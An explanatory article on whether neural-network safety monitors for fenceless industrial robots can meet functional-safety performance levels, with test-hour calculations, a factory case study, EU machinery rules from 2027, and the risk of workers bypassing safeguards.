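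| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 1.1 years |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 11 years |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 38 years |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 114 years |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1,140 years |

The designer picks the required level by judging how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues arrived at level c for the small arm with an overhead camera described earlier, one below the level d they give for standard industrial robots.

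The designer also has to know what happens when a part breaks. At level d, two channels usually check each other, so a single fault can't disable the function. A learned monitor can partly meet this requirement. A simple timer can stop the arm if the software hangs, and a second program can check that the camera image is still changing. But when a network runs normally and gives a low score to an image of a hand, no part has broken, so these checks don't detect the mistake.

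Third, the function must be independent of the controller it guards. A monitor that runs on the same computer as the policy stops working if that computer crashes. If it also uses the policy's image encoder, it shares the policy's blind spots.

The benefit of a second channel depends on how independently the two channels fail. Suppose each fails dangerously at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour, and a daily test finds any channel that has failed. If the channels fail independently, both fail on the same day at a rate of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour. If 2 percent of failures disable both channels at once, the total rate is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, which is level d. If half of the failures disable both, as might happen with two networks trained on the same images, the total rate is $5 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, which is only level b.

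### Three million hours of testing

Manufacturers calculate the failure rate of relays and scanners from component data, the layout of the channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect. No such component data exist for a neural network's mistakes, so the obvious alternative is to run the system and count failures.

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below $\lambda$, the tester needs a failure-free period long enough to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

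$$T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For the upper limit of level d, $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, so the test takes 3 million hours, or 342 years. A hundred robots running continuously would need almost three and a half years. One dangerous failure during the test would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours. Even level c requires 1 million hours without a dangerous failure.

Test hours with nobody in the stop zone provide little evidence, because a monitor can miss a person only when one is there. If someone enters the zone four times an hour, level d allows the monitor to miss one visit in 4 million, and a test would need 12 million visits without a miss. This calculation includes misses from any cause, because the danger to the person is the same. The standard's calculation deals mainly with broken parts, so designers have to handle mistakes by intact software separately,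 through the way they specify, write and test it.

Retraining the network also restarts the count, unless the designer can show that the new version is at least as good as the old one. Few companies would keep a network unchanged for the years such a test takes.

In a 900-frame video, the camera system by Amaya-Mejía and colleagues correctly placed people in the stop zone in 91.5 percent of cases. A person missed in one frame may be found in the next, so this doesn't mean the system would miss one visit in 12. The system needs to reach level c, but they don't report how long the misses lasted or give a failure rate per hour, so their results don't show that it does.

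### What protects people now

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers several ways for people to work near a moving robot. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as a person approaches, so that it is still before they can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact within set limits. With hand guiding, a person moves the arm directly, usually while holding down a switch that stops the arm when released. The robot's own safety controller monitors its speed, position and standstill, and triggers a rated stop if any of them leaves the permitted range.

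The sensor for separation monitoring is often a safety laser scanner. It sweeps a beam across a flat plane and measures how long the light takes to return. If anything enters a field the installer has drawn, two output channels switch off and the robot stops. The manufacturer rates the scanner for the smallest and darkest object it must detect. The scanner doesn't have to recognise a person, so a worker in unusual clothing stops the robot as reliably as one in overalls. It can't detect a hand reaching over the plane, which is one reason the separation formula includes an allowance for reaching.

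An inspector can check these limits directly, using a tape measure and a test rod for the scanner field and a force gauge for the contact. A learned definition of normal has no boundary the inspector can measure this way, so if the alarm responds to a bare hand 30 centimetres from the gripper, the inspector still doesn't know whether it would respond to a gloved hand, or to the same hand under evening light.

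A more basic difficulty with prediction error is that "something unusual is happening" has no agreed boundary. Without one, nobody can say how many alarms the system should have raised, so its failure rate is undefined however long the test runs. A tester can count errors when the system detects something that is either true or false, such as whether a person is in the stop zone. A designer can therefore solve the problem by narrowing the alarm to a particular event, such as an external torque above 9 newton-metres on a joint. Collision detection on robot arms works this way, and it is the form of prediction error that best fits the existing rules.

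Fixed limits also miss some hazards. A scanner field stays the same size whether the arm holds a sponge or a knife, unless someone has programmed it to change. A learned alarm might react to a slipping load or an oscillating joint even when the robot is within all its rated limits.

### A learned monitor on a production line

In April 2026, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues at the robot maker Neuromeka published results from a learned safety monitor used around people in a factory (*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*). The station had two robot arms that inserted cables into electric motors and soldered them. It stood without a fence on the company's production line in Pohang, South Korea. It made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, while a worker came by every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and collect finished motors.

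A laser sensor at the corner of the station measures the surroundings in three dimensions. A neural network converts the points into a map of small cubes and marks those that an obstacle occupies. The stop zone covers the arms' working area, and the slow-down zone extends 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table. The arms stop if more than 0.1 percent of the stop zone is occupied, and slow to 70 percent of normal speed if only the slow-down zone passes that threshold. A light on the table shows workers which mode is active, and the arms resume by themselves once the zones are clear.

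The monitor detects presence and doesn't use prediction error. It stops the arms when a worker walks up at the usual time and stands in the usual place, even though the visit is predictable. It doesn't respond when someone trips and falls outside both zones.

A trigger of 0.1 percent of a zone may be close to the size of a hand. The network's map measures 0.9 by 2.35 by 1.65 metres and is divided into about 28,000 cubes with 5-centimetre sides. If a zone filled half of the map, the trigger would be 14 cubes. A flat hand touches between 8 and 30, depending on how it lies across the grid, so a hand without much of the forearm might not set off the trigger. The network learned from 7 minutes and 23 seconds of real recordings, mixed with simulated scenes that used boxes 30 to 50 centimetres long as obstacles. A rated scanner would come with a stated minimum object size.

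Kim and colleagues calculated the energy of a blunt collision at the reduced speed. The faster arm reached 0.295 joules, below the limits they used for the hand (0.49), arms (1.30 to 1.50) and chest (1.60), but 2.7 times the limit for the face (0.11). They consider contact with the face unlikely because the arms work below head height, and note that cutting the reduced speed to 43 percent would meet the face limit. However, a worker bending over the table to inspect a joint would bring their face down to the arms' height. The calculation also leaves out clamping and burns, although one of the arms carries a soldering iron.

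Collision energy grows with the square of speed, so 0.295 joules at 70 percent speed becomes about 0.60 joules at full speed, which is above the limit for a hand. The arms run at full speed when the network finds nobody. If it missed a hand, the collision could therefore exceed the limit that the slow-down was meant to meet, which makes the network a safety function in practice.

Kim and colleagues state that the monitor is a research prototype, not a certified safety system, and that certification would need more rigorous validation. The run included only roughly 20 to 26 visits by the worker. Even if the monitor missed none of 25 visits, its true miss rate could still be as high as 11 percent at 95 percent confidence.

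### The European rules from January 2027

The new machinery law applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Its list of high-risk products includes both separately sold safety components and systems built into machines, when they have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure a safety function.

Third-party assessment is compulsory for products on this list, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. An outside body must examine a sample of the product, approve and audit the manufacturer's quality system, or inspect the individual machine. If the system is built into a robot, the requirement doesn't cover the rest of the robot. An ordinary scanner that detects people is on a less strict list, so its manufacturer can assess it internally, provided it applies harmonised standards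 that cover all the relevant requirements.

The law's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory. On its website, the company Cristal Standards (2025) reads the term as covering behaviour learned during training as well as continuous learning. That is only one company's reading, but a manufacturer planning to use a frozen network should probably prepare for outside assessment until official guidance settles the question.

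Several technical requirements in the European Union's law bear directly on learned alarms:

- The manufacturer has to set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard.
- If part of a protective device fails or is missing, the moving parts have to stop or be unable to start.
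- Software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour have to allow recording of data on their safety decisions. The data must be kept for a year.
- Users must be able to test the safety functions where this applies.

The first of these would make it hard to use the self-adjusting thresholds described earlier, because a few real alarms in a row can switch such a monitor off. A supervisor who teaches the monitor to ignore certain images could cause the same problem. A manufacturer could still collect new examples during operation, but it would have to retrain and check the monitor before installing the new version.

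In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved machinery into a group of products to which most requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, no longer apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The machinery law itself still applies from January 2027.

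EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains in its guide *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the change will in principle spare manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act. *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, an opinion article in Social Europe, objects to the change because AI increasingly does tasks that mechanical guards or human judgement used to do. The amendment does require protection consistent with the AI Act, so this objection is hard to judge until the Commission writes the new requirements.

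International standards are less advanced. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, distinguishes between AI that carries out a safety function, AI that only helps diagnose a safety system, and AI outside the safety system that can still affect how often that system has to act. It also sorts AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can apply to them. But a technical report contains guidance and no requirements, so a manufacturer can't certify a product against it. ISO and IEC have been working on a follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

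### An extra layer or a certified one

One way to use a learned alarm is to let it add caution to a rated system and never remove any. The speed limit is then

$$v = \min(v_{\text{rated}}, v_{\text{learned}})$$

where the rated safety controller enforces $v_{\text{rated}}$ whatever the learned software does. If the rated limit is 0.5 metres per second and the alarm requests 0.3, the arm moves at 0.3. If the alarm misses a person and allows 1.0, the arm still moves at no more than 0.5. The learned alarm can only cause needless slowing, provided that slowing or stopping is safe at that moment.

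The soldering station could have used this arrangement with little loss of speed. By the energy calculation above, a rated speed limit at 90 percent of normal would keep a blunt collision within the limit for a hand, even if the network missed it. The network could then slow the arms further when someone approached. Clamping, burns and contact with the face would still need separate protection.

The drawback is that the designer can't use the alarm to justify a shorter separation distance or a higher speed, so a company pays for the alarm and its false stops without getting a faster or smaller work cell. The alarm also can't be counted as protection against a hazard that no rated device covers, so the designer has to address that hazard in the risk assessment some other way, for example by changing the tool.

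The argument for certification is that the network does not have to meet the safety target alone. A designer can freeze it, restrict it to one station with fixed lighting, stop the robot when the input falls outside tested conditions, and add a second channel that works differently. Adding the second channel can appear to greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the learned channel misses one visit in 1,000, a rate that 3,000 test visits without a miss would support. To reach the target of one missed visit in 4 million, the second channel could miss one in 4,000, which about 12,000 test visits would support. The two tests would need about 15,000 visits in total instead of 12 million.

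This saving depends on the channels missing different visits. If a shared cause makes the second channel miss 1 percent of the visits that the learned channel misses, the pair misses one visit in 100,000, which is 40 times the allowed rate. Testing each channel separately would not reveal these shared misses, so the designer has to use the physics of the two sensors to argue that the channels fail independently.

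Certification along these lines seems achievable for detecting people in a marked zone, because the task is well defined and a second sensor can check the result. For a general alarm that responds to anything unusual, the extra layer is the better choice at present. The designer can't yet specify what the alarm should catch, so a second channel can't check whether it responded correctly.

### Lost production and disabled safeguards

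Even justified stops cost output. Kim and colleagues recorded the production of ten motors with workers present, then replayed the recordings with different safety rules:

| Safety rule | Extra production time | Motors in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| No slowing or stopping | – | 181 |
| Learned monitor with fixed zones | 9% | 166 |
| Learned monitor with zones that follow the arms | 11% | 163 |
| Stop if the sensor detects anything within 0.2 metres of the table | 23% | 147 |

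The last column shows their percentages applied to the normal 159-second cycle. The actual run was fairly close to the estimate for fixed zones, since 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes is 172 seconds each, or 8 percent more than normal.

The simple rule is a weak baseline, however, because it stops for a single stray measurement and has no slow-down zone, which a well-designed system with rated scanners would usually have. The comparison also counts only lost time and not missed people, so a monitor that missed half of the visits would have scored even better. Still, the comparison shows why a company would want something more selective. The engineers replaced an earlier version of the station's monitor, which used hand-written rules, because it raised many false alarms among the clutter.

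Frequent stops also give people a reason to disable the safeguard. German accident insurers estimated in 2006 that more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines were bypassed, permanently or some of the time. That survey covered conventional safeguards such as interlocked doors, and comparable figures for learned alarms don't seem to exist. Workers would have the same motive to bypass a learned alarm, though, and software makes it easier. Defeating a door switch takes a tool or a spare magnet, but a worker may be able to quieten an alarm by moving a slider on a screen, which nobody walking past would notice.

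EU law requires protective devices that are not easy to bypass and a record of changes to the machine's software or configuration. A designer can lock the threshold and log each attempt to change it, but workers will still want to bypass the alarm if the robot stops for no reason 20 times a shift. Removing the reason for bypassing it is more effective. The alarm can slow the arm before stopping it, show the worker the cause, and let the arm resume by itself once a rated sensor confirms that the area is clear. The law allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without human action if this creates no hazard.
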